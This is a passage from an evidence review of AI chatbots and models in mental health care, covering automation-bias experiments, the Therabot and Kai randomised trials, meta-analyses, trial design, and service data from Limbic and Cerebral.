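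Other studies using full sessions or transcripts have had results less favourable to chatbots. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) describes a survey in which 75 professionals and trainees used the CTRS to rate one transcript by ChatGPT and one by a human therapist. The human's was rated higher, but with only one transcript from each, the difference could easily reflect the choice of therapist. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* covers a study at Aarhus University in which 65 students had complete CBT sessions with a chatbot. The chatbot managed the basics but adapted poorly to individuals. Neither study tested the Limbic Layer, so they don't contradict Rollwage and colleagues' result, but they suggest that the result should not be extended to chatbots in general.

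The clinicians clearly preferred the AI, but the participants' own ratings showed no significant difference between the AI and the therapists. It is unclear whose ratings better predict recovery. The CTRS measures how skilfully someone conducted a session, but the success of CBT also depends on whether patients come back and practise what they learned. Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Agents Are Coming* and conclude that even a system technically able to conduct therapy by itself and follow the treatment faithfully would not automatically be an effective treatment.

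Rollwage and colleagues looked at recovery in a separate analysis without random assignment. It covered 19,674 conversations by 8,920 users of Limbic's app, who were either members of the public in North America or NHS patients using the app alongside human therapy. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of the people with the most exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less exposure.

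The app uses the Limbic Layer most during structured therapy sessions and least in open conversation, so people who work through the sessions get more of it. These people may also be more motivated or less severely ill. For example, persistent users might recover 60% of the time and other users 25%, regardless of the software. If persistent users made up 76% of the high-exposure group and 22% of the other group, the recovery rates would be 52% and 33%, almost exactly the reported figures. The reported difference may come partly from the Limbic Layer and partly from differences between users. Only a trial that randomly assigns people to the app and follows their symptoms could show how much each contributes.

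### Drafts for therapists to edit

A model can also draft messages for therapists. In internet-based CBT, patients work through exercises online, and a therapist supports them with written messages. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could write these messages well enough to be used as drafts. They wrote five fictional messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Each message got one reply from an experienced therapist and one from Llama 3.1 70B, which ran on local computers to mimic the privacy that real patient data would need.

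Fifty-four clinicians rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The model averaged 4.00 for overall quality and the therapists 3.96. The therapists scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 3.93 against 3.85. The clearest difference was in empathy, where the model scored 4.31 and the therapists 4.08. In written comments, the raters were more critical of the model. They often called its replies polished but generic, and some thought it showed too much empathy and challenged patients too little, which could reinforce avoidance. Only 30 raters left comments, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to do so.

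The blinding was only partly successful. Raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's, where guessing would give 50%, partly because the therapists' writing was less tidy. With 54 raters, the average scores are fairly precise for these ten replies, but the study used only five patient messages, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would handle another patient.

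Lamm and colleagues could not measure time saved because no therapist in the study worked from a draft. The therapists took a median of 18 minutes to write a reply, so working from a draft would have to take less time than that. If a therapist spent four minutes reading a draft and checking it against the patient's history, then ten minutes rewriting the generic parts, the draft would save four minutes. If the draft misleads the therapist, it may save no time. Lamm and colleagues cite a study of model-written drafts in another medical service that found no reduction in time per message.

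### When the advice is wrong

People who argue for keeping a clinician in charge assume that the clinician will catch the model's mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite good evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two forms: errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no warning.

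Errors of commission are easy to study because researchers can plant them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group saw recommendations without errors, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

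The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if those doctors did as well as the first group on the rest, their scores on the cases with errors would be about 28 points lower. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice. Real advice is also unlikely to be wrong half the time, and doctors might learn to distrust a system that was.

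Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly against a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the readers to trust the rest. A clinic that starts using a generally reliable model would create much the same conditions.

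Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors do not copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart (its F1 was 0.57), and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the analysis did not focus on cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that reveal automation bias.

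Clinicians can also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial comparing doctors using a language model with doctors using conventional resources. Bean and colleagues summarise the trial as showing no improvement in the doctors' clinical reasoning. Medical Economics (2026) cites a review of 52 studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone, and notes that highly trained experts are especially likely to override a machine's advice. The experiments with planted errors found the opposite tendency, and the same clinicians may well show both.

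All of this evidence comes from outside mental health care. Psychiatrists may find it harder than radiologists to reject a wrong suggestion, because they rarely have a scan or blood test that contradicts it, but they can ask the patient more questions. An experiment with planted errors in psychiatric cases would be cheap and put no patients at risk, since it needs only written or filmed cases.

### Suicide-risk alerts at Vanderbilt

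An accurate alert has no effect if nobody acts on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of showing an alert in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The alerts came from a model that estimates risk from the diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details in health records. It is not a language model and does not use conversations, but the trial is still relevant because a language model's risk warnings would have to reach clinicians in a similar way.

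The model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. The trial included the 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) where the estimate was at least 2%. The system then randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up window that interrupted their work or a small notice in the patient's record that was easy to overlook.

| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Notice in the record (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
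| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits a year earlier, so the pop-up nearly tripled the rate. The notice did no better than having no alert and may have done worse. One possible reason is that clinicians, who received pop-ups for some of their patients, took the absence of a pop-up as reassurance about the others. That would be an error of omission, but the trial wasn't designed to test for it.

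The pop-up's apparent effect depends on the outcome chosen. The 42% figure is based on clinicians who clicked to say they would assess the patient, but only about half of those visits have a documented assessment. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, but the 22% figure for documented assessments is safer for a service that wants to know how many patients the alert would reach.

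Walsh and colleagues recorded no suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thoughts in either group in the following 30 days. They note that the trial was too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts. But the model's predictions implied about 19 attempts among the 561 patients, based on an average risk of about 3.4% in the pop-up group and 3.3% in the other. Clinicians documented only 74 assessments, so assessments are unlikely to have prevented all of these attempts. The hospital's records may have missed some events, such as attempts treated elsewhere, or the model's probabilities may have been much too high for neurology patients. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (2022) reports that about a fifth of the patients used to train the model had attempted suicide, which may have inflated its probabilities.

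### What such experiments need to measure

An experiment with clinicians should record their decisions with and without the model and check them against a reference standard, because a model can change decisions without improving them. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who tested patients for conditions such as malaria. After seeing a model's advice, the workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders and thought their notes had improved, but they got no better at choosing which patients to test.

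Over-reliance and under-reliance need separate measurements, because the benefit of a model depends on both. Suppose clinicians working alone are right about 75 of 100 cases, and a model is right about 80. The model corrects 20 of the clinicians' 25 mistakes but gives wrong advice on 15 of the cases that they would have got right. The number of cases they get right with the model's help is then:

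75 + (20 × share of good corrections accepted) − (15 × share of misleading advice accepted)

| Good corrections accepted | Misleading advice accepted | Cases right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 88 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 50% | 77.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 72 |

Clinicians using a model can do better than either would alone, or worse than they would have done without it. Measuring the model's effect on their decisions requires knowing what they would have decided by themselves. Researchers can ask for a first answer before showing the model's advice, although committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it. They can instead use a control group that works without the model, but the trial in Pakistan had no such group.

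The experiment also needs enough wrong advice to study. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, observing 60 responses to wrong advice takes about 1,200 case readings. Planting extra errors reduces the number of readings needed, but too many would make clinicians more suspicious than they would be in practice. A reasonable compromise is to plant the kinds of errors the model actually makes, at a somewhat higher rate, and, as Dratsch and colleagues did, to begin with a long run of correct advice.

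Researchers should time the whole task. For a drafting tool, that means from opening the patient's message to sending the reply, including any time spent writing instructions for the model. For an alert, it includes time spent on false alarms. Researchers should keep measuring for several months, because clinicians may get faster by learning to use the tool well or by no longer checking its output.

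The experiment should also count missed cases among unflagged patients. At Vanderbilt, 7,136 visits fell below the threshold or otherwise stayed outside the trial, and Walsh and colleagues did not compare how often clinicians asked those patients about suicide before and after the alerts began. If clinicians came to rely on the pop-up and asked everyone else less often, they could miss people they would previously have found. A trial could detect this by randomly assigning whole clinics to use the alert or not, and assessing a random sample of unflagged patients in both groups.

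## Randomised trials with patients

To find out whether patients get better, researchers have to track their symptoms for weeks or months, because clinicians can admire a chatbot's replies and users can follow its advice without anyone's depression improving. Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the chatbot, because many people with depression or anxiety improve anyway, and people tend to join a study when they feel unusually bad. A before-and-after comparison includes all of that improvement in the chatbot's apparent effect.

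A randomised trial adds a group that doesn't get the chatbot and assigns patients to the groups at random. The groups should then be alike on average in severity, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the cause is either the treatment or a difference in how the trial handled or questioned the groups.

This protection covers only the groups formed by random assignment. Trials therefore usually use an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which counts everyone in their original group, including people who stopped using the chatbot. Comparing heavy users with light users within a trial loses the protection and has the same weakness as the analysis of Limbic's app.

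### Therabot and the 51% figure

In March 2025, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a *generative* chatbot, which composes its replies with a language model instead of following a script as older rule-based chatbots do. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the trial in detail. The 210 participants were US adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Only seven participants dropped out.

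Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell in both groups.

| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The trial's best-known result is a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, reported in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. This figure compares Therabot users' symptoms at eight weeks with their own symptoms at the start. If their fall of 7.93 points was a 51% reduction, they started at about 15.5 points. A waitlist group that started at the same level would have fallen by 27%, so only about 24 of the 51 percentage points can be attributed to getting Therabot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) still quoted the 51% figure more than a year later.

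A difference of 3.5 points is still worthwhile. If the 142 participants with depression were split evenly between the groups, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 5.5. The 5-point fall that clinicians often treat as meaningful applies to one person's change, not to the difference between two averages. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 57% of Therabot users and 35% of the waitlist group would have improved by at least 5 points in four weeks, or roughly one extra person for every four or five given the chatbot. The groups also differed by 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety and 0.82 on concerns about weight, both large effects by the usual convention.

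Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no therapy group, so this comparison relies on other studies with different patients. About 27% of participants were also receiving other treatment.

The trial tested Therabot under staff supervision. Staff reviewed the chatbot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant if something was wrong. According to a summary by Dartmouth's own Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

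The roughly 100 people who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, and staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. Safety contacts were more frequent relative to the number of people, with 15 among 106, or about one for every seven. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need around 14,000 such contacts over a similar period. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

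### Kai against group therapy

A larger trial compared a chatbot with both human treatment and a waitlist. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to one of three groups for 12 weeks. In the first, 336 students used Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and mixes open conversation with exercises from CBT and other therapies. Another 331 attended weekly group therapy, and 328 went on a waitlist.

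At 12 weeks, anxiety scores on the GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21, had changed by 2.17 points more in the Kai group than in group therapy (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and by 2.15 points more than on the waitlist. Depression fell by 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waitlist (1.35 to 2.63), but not significantly more than in group therapy. PTSD symptoms did not differ between the groups.

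The same team's *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026) has the same registration number and nearly identical results for 977 students, so it appears to describe the same trial. Anyone pooling studies should count the two papers as one trial. The second paper gives each group's average scores, which make the result easier to interpret.

| | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
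|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety, group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety, waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression, Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression, group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression, waitlist | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.91 points with Kai, and more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The Kai group would presumably have got worse too without treatment, so this doesn't invalidate the result. The trial ran from April to October 2025, when Israel was at war, and a chatbot that stops anxiety from rising in such a period is useful. But the effect might be different in calmer times.

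Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, but this was a weak test because group therapy did no better than the waitlist. Anxiety scores rose as much in the therapy groups as on the waitlist, even though the therapy students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. Each group had about 20 people, which left little time for any one student's problems. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's lead there was only 0.65 points, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

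Most of the students were only mildly ill. At the start, about 30% scored 10 or more for anxiety, the usual cut-off for clinical concern. Among these students, 56.5% of Kai users had dropped below the cut-off by week 12, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waitlist. The corresponding figures for depression were 46.5%, 26.4% and 14.1%. Three months later, the differences for depression were no longer significant.

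ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that 61% of the Kai group were still active in week 12. No serious adverse events occurred. Four Kai users and five people in group therapy had brief increases in distress, and nobody left the trial because of an adverse event. But a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a blog post by the developer of an AI journaling tool, reports that the wish to see a therapist fell among Kai users and rose among students on the waitlist. It is hard to say whether this is good or bad. Students who feel better may need less help, but PTSD symptoms did not respond to Kai, so a traumatised student who stopped looking for a therapist could end up worse off. Tracking the students' actual use of care would help to separate these possibilities.

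### Smaller trials and null results

A therapy chatbot should also do better than the free assistant already on people's phones. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app built on a short form of goal-focused counselling, with ChatGPT and with no intervention. After three weeks, depression had fallen significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the control group. The two chatbots did not differ significantly, and there were no significant effects on other outcomes.

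The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a sample of 147 people, or about 49 per group. A trial of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations or more. The added value of a therapy design could well be smaller, so the lack of a significant difference would not show that the two chatbots are equally good.

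*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, over a longer follow-up of one year, giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports the same finding, apparently from the same trial.

Having access to a chatbot is a weaker treatment than using it regularly. If a chatbot lowered depression scores by 3 points in people who used it regularly, but only one in five did, the average benefit of offering it would be 0.6 points. People who feel well also have less room to improve, and Shroff notes that only about one in eight women have depressive symptoms around pregnancy and birth. A trial can therefore find no average benefit even if the chatbot helps a few people. But the average is the relevant result for a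 health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to every mother.

Some trials address an earlier question, whether a company can add generative replies to its product without making it worse. Campellone and colleagues (2025), in a trial from Woebot Health, concluded that generative AI could preserve the user experience with the right guardrails. This finding is useful for developers, but it provides little evidence on whether the new version relieves depression better than the old one.

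### Pooling the trials

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of several trials into one average effect. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the most recent one on generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. Across 20 randomised trials, chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). Given the spread of scores in the Kai trial, this is about 1 point on the PHQ-9. Therabot's advantage of 3.5 points was well above the average, at nearly 0.6 standard deviations of the changes in its own trial.

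Even the average is uncertain, because a more cautious method of calculating the confidence interval gave a range from a 0.46 reduction to a 0.04 increase, which includes zero. The reduction in anxiety, 0.14, was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people beyond three months, and most reported little about safety.

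Other reviews give larger averages, partly because they include different chatbots:

- *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) pooled 27 trials and found a reduction in depression of 0.55 standard deviations, with low certainty.
- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) found a reduction of 0.40 across ten trials, but almost exactly no effect on anxiety across eight.
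- *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), on adolescents and young adults, found 0.43 across 17 comparisons. The most reliable effect came from chatbots that retrieve prepared replies. The estimate for generative chatbots was too imprecise to be significant.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, note that most earlier reviews covered rule-based or retrieval-based chatbots. Those reviews' average results should therefore not be used to advertise a product built on a language model. The averages also provide no evidence that generative chatbots work better than scripted ones, but the two types were mostly tested in different trials, with different participants and control groups. A fair comparison would test both types in the same trial, delivering the same therapy.

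An average effect is also a poor guide to a particular chatbot, so a company cannot use it as evidence for its own untested product. In the review of 27 trials, the 95% prediction interval for a new trial ran from a reduction of 1.23 standard deviations to an increase of 0.13. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026) pooled 11 trials and found an even wider interval, from a reduction of 1.50 to an increase of 0.58.

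### What the 16% figure counts

A review of 160 chatbot studies by Hua and colleagues, published in *World Psychiatry* in 2025, classed 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots as tests of clinical efficacy and 77% as early validation. The review appears to be the source of the figure writers often use when they claim that only 16% of language-model chatbot interventions have undergone rigorous clinical efficacy testing. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) found this claim at the start of an April 2026 preprint by Suhas BN, Andrew Sherrill and colleagues.

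The review counted published studies, not chatbots. One product may have several studies while many others have none, so the share of products tested could be much lower than 16%. A study that tests efficacy may also be poorly designed or find no benefit. The count covers studies published up to 2024, before the Therabot and Kai trials. It supports the general point that most research at that time had not measured patients' outcomes, but it is not a current estimate.

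### Choosing a fair comparison

Almost any treatment looks effective when compared with a waitlist. People who get a chatbot also get attention and hope, while those on the waitlist may be disappointed, or may put off seeking other help because they expect treatment soon. A waitlist comparison cannot separate these effects from the effect of what the chatbot said.

One argument for waitlist controls is that many patients really do wait for treatment. The National Elf Service cites the head of an NHS mental health trust who said that waits for psychological therapy now exceed a year. For these patients, a chatbot that is better than nothing is useful, whatever the reason it helps. People on a waitlist can also use ChatGPT on their own, and if they do, a trial would understate the benefit compared with having no chatbot at all.

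The right control group depends on the claim the trial is supposed to support.

| Control group | What it would mean if the chatbot did better |
|---|---|
| Waitlist | Offering the chatbot is better than making people wait |
| Workbook with the same exercises | Conversation adds something to the exercises |
| General-purpose chatbot | The therapy design adds something to ordinary chat |
| Human therapy | The chatbot is better than that therapy, as delivered in the trial |

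The last three are *active controls*. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, note that earlier reviews often mixed different types of control group, and treat the strength of the comparison as a separate question. An average taken across waitlists and active controls can't be used to answer any of the questions in the table.

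Showing that a chatbot is about as good as therapy requires a *non-inferiority trial*, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot can be and still be acceptable. A chatbot can pass such a trial easily if the therapy is poor. In Shoshani and colleagues' Kai trial, a chatbot with no effect on anxiety would have matched the group therapy. The waitlist group in that trial exposed this problem, and other trials that compare chatbots with therapy should include one too.

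Active controls make trials more expensive because they require more participants. A trial needs about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. The 0.21 figure comes from trials with all kinds of controls, and the difference between a chatbot and a good alternative is likely to be smaller.

### Expectations and self-reported symptoms

Participants in the Therabot and Kai trials knew which group they were in, and they rated their own symptoms. People who have used a friendly chatbot for weeks may rate their symptoms as slightly milder than they are, and people still waiting for treatment may rate theirs as slightly worse. If this bias shifted each group's depression score by half a point, it would account for one point of Kai's two-point advantage over the waitlist.

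The Kai results give some reason to think that hope alone was not responsible. Students in group therapy also knew they were getting treatment, and most said it was helpful, yet their anxiety rose as much as it did among students on the waitlist. But they may have expected less from group therapy, particularly if they had joined the study to try an AI. This would be easier to check if everyone were asked before the trial how much they expected each treatment to help.

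Researchers can't hide from people that they are on a waitlist. In a trial of two chatbots, they can at least avoid telling participants which one they expect to work better. They can also use *blinded assessors*, interviewers who rate each person's symptoms without knowing the group. ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the registry entry for the Kai trial, states that only the outcome assessor would be blinded. But the students reported their own outcomes in questionnaires, so in practice they were the assessors, and they knew their groups.

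Self-reports still belong in these trials, because distress is partly how people feel and a clinician can misjudge it. A good trial would report both questionnaires and blinded interviews. If a chatbot improved only the questionnaire scores, readers would have reason to suspect that patients' expectations contributed. Records of sick leave, new prescriptions and emergency visits would add evidence that depends less on anyone's opinion.

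### Longer follow-up and missing people

The Therabot trial reported results only up to eight weeks. Depression often returns after months or years, so a treatment can look successful in a short trial without changing the course of the illness. The Kai trial lasted longer and included a follow-up three months after treatment, but only 629 of the 977 students in the second paper took part in the follow-up.

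About 35% of students in each of the three groups were lost to follow-up. The similar rates are reassuring but don't rule out bias, because people may leave for different reasons, such as getting worse while using a chatbot or getting better while on a waitlist. At follow-up, depression scores were 1.79 points lower with Kai than on the waitlist. If Kai made no difference to the students who were lost, the average benefit across all students would be only about 1.15 points.

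Researchers can't reasonably leave ill people untreated for a year, so a longer trial could give the control group ordinary care or a workbook. Researchers should pay participants to complete the later assessments, whether or not they still use the chatbot, and phone those who stop replying.

### People at high risk

Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with acute suicidality, psychosis or other severe disorders, as well as anyone already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Their results therefore provide little evidence about these groups, even though people in all of them can download a chatbot. The results also do not show that Kai is safe without supervision, because licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that its software flagged and could contact the student.

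Early trials can reasonably exclude people in danger, because someone might die if an unproven chatbot gives a bad answer. But if every trial excludes them, they will first use the chatbot after its public release, when there may be no staff watching. Later trials could admit people at gradually higher risk, with clinicians on call and rules agreed beforehand for stopping the trial. Both trial groups would need the same access to those clinicians, since otherwise the trial would partly measure the benefit of human help.

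### Independent teams and fixed models

Developers have usually run the trials of their own chatbots. The laboratory that developed Therabot also tested it. According to Hurroz, the lead author of the Kai trial and one other author hold shares in the company behind Kai, and one of them works there. Developers are well placed to run the first trials because they know the product and are willing to pay for the work. As precautions, Shoshani and colleagues had an assistant with no ties to the company handle the randomisation and kept the analysts from knowing which group was which.

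Other choices can still favour a product, including which outcomes to emphasise. Public registration before a trial begins makes such choices visible. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* calls the Kai trial pre-registered, but it says data collection began on 10 April 2025, and the registration dates from 12 May. The registry also lists six primary outcomes, but the *JAMA Network Open* abstract reports only five, leaving out substance use. None of this shows that anyone chose the results to suit Kai, but readers would have to take much less on trust if an independent team ran a trial, registered it before starting and made the data open.

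Even an independent trial can become outdated before publication. The Kai trial ended in October 2025 and its results appeared in April 2026, while a developer can replace a model several times a year. Readers often can't tell which version of a model a study used. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed-source models without giving enough information to identify the version.

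If the chatbot keeps changing during a trial, the trial tests a mixture of versions that nobody will be able to use again. The simplest remedy is to freeze the model, its instructions and its safety filters for the length of the trial, even though a newer model may well be better, and to publish the exact version. If an urgent safety fix is necessary, the researchers should record its date and compare results before and after it.

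A full trial for every update would be impractical. Developers could repeat their safety tests after minor changes. After major ones, they could randomly assign some users to the old version and some to the new, and give both groups the symptom questionnaires used in the original trial. This could show whether patients do as well with the new version as with the one that passed the trial, but not whether the new version is better than no treatment.

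## Data from models in live services

Once a service uses a model, its records can cover far more people than a trial could recruit, including some whom trials exclude. The records can show who uses the model, how long patients wait and how many of the model's flags are correct. It is harder to tell whether patients benefit, because people choose whether to use the model, some leave, and services change other things at the same time.

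### Limbic in England's talking-therapy services

NHS Talking Therapies treats adults with depression and anxiety, who can refer themselves. Limbic sells these services two tools. The first, Limbic Access, is a chatbot on the service's website that takes referrals. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, it collects contact details, eligibility information, and depression and anxiety scores that services don't usually have at that stage. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* describes how the chatbot directs people who report an acute risk, such as suicidal intent, to emergency services and alerts the clinical service.

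In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (2024), Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues used the records of 129,400 patients to compare 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that did not. Referrals rose by 15% at the services that adopted it and by 6% at the others. For a service that used to get 1,000 referrals, the difference is about 90 referrals.

The comparison group makes it unlikely that a national rise in demand explains the whole difference. But services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and one that buys a chatbot may also redesign its website or advertise in new places. All six researchers listed Limbic, which had a direct interest in the result, as an affiliation in the preprint by Habicht and colleagues. A rise in referrals also doesn't show that anyone got better, and if the number of therapists stayed the same, 90 more patients could just mean a longer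 queue.

The second tool, Limbic Care, is a generative chatbot that helps patients with CBT exercises between sessions with a human therapist. In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025) followed 244 patients in group CBT at five services. Therapists offered everyone the app at the first session. The intervention group was the 150 patients who downloaded and used it, and the control group was the 94 who used ordinary worksheets instead.

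| Outcome | App users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Sessions missed | 15 percentage points lower |
| Dropped out of therapy | 23 points lower |
| Recovered | 25 points higher |
| Reliably recovered | 21 points higher |

The NHS counts patients as recovered when their scores fall below the clinical cut-offs. Reliable recovery also requires a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. The two groups had similar starting scores, and the analysis adjusted for these scores and for differences in gender and sexual orientation. It could not adjust for motivation, which probably affected both who installed the app and who kept attending therapy.

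Dropout makes the recovery figures especially hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of patients who finish therapy recover, but only 10% of those who leave early do. A 23-point difference in dropout would then account for 11.5 points of the recovery gap. Those points are a real benefit if the app kept people in therapy, but not if people who were already losing interest didn't install it.

The study also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app did better. The correlation with reliable recovery was only 0.17, and patients who stay in therapy longer have more weeks to complete exercises. Use fell from 79% of the app group in the first week to 19% in the sixth. Limbic's research team was improving the system during this period, so the results don't come from a single version.

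The services' records could provide a better comparison, between all patients in these groups and all patients in the previous year's groups. This would avoid the bias from patients choosing whether to use the app, though other changes between the years could still distort the result. If the app really adds 21 points among the 61% who use it, reliable recovery across everyone offered it should rise by about 13 points. Habicht, Dina and colleagues call for a randomised trial. They also estimate that the app is worth £228 per patient, but this assumes that it caused the entire 21-point difference.

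Limbic has since randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms to the app or to a PDF workbook with the same exercises. People used the app much more than the workbook, but symptoms improved about equally on average in both groups. The participants had no therapist, so the trial doesn't settle whether the app helps alongside group CBT.

### Crisis messages at Cerebral

Cerebral, an American telehealth company, lets patients message their care team about anything from appointments to thoughts of suicide. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's Crisis Message Detector, which looks for messages about crises, including suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and self-injury. The system predates the spread of large language models and is much simpler. It discards any message that contains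 none of 275 words and phrases common in crises, then scores the rest with a statistical model based on word patterns. Every ten minutes it posts likely crises to a channel where specialists read them.

In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages. The published results imply roughly these counts:

| | Crisis | Presumed not a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 516 | 266 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 101,672 |

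The system had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 66% and a sensitivity of about 97%. That PPV is impressive when only about one message in 200 is a crisis. Before building the system, the team asked clinicians and managers how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20. In practice, staff read about one false alarm for every two real crises, so the system could flag many more messages and still stay within that limit.

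An earlier test on stored messages had found a much lower specificity, 12%. To get enough crises, the team had included messages that patients sent in the week before a known crisis, and many of the harmless ones sounded alarming. Most messages in the live service were easier to rule out as crises. This enriched test set made the model look worse than it was, although such sets often make models look better.

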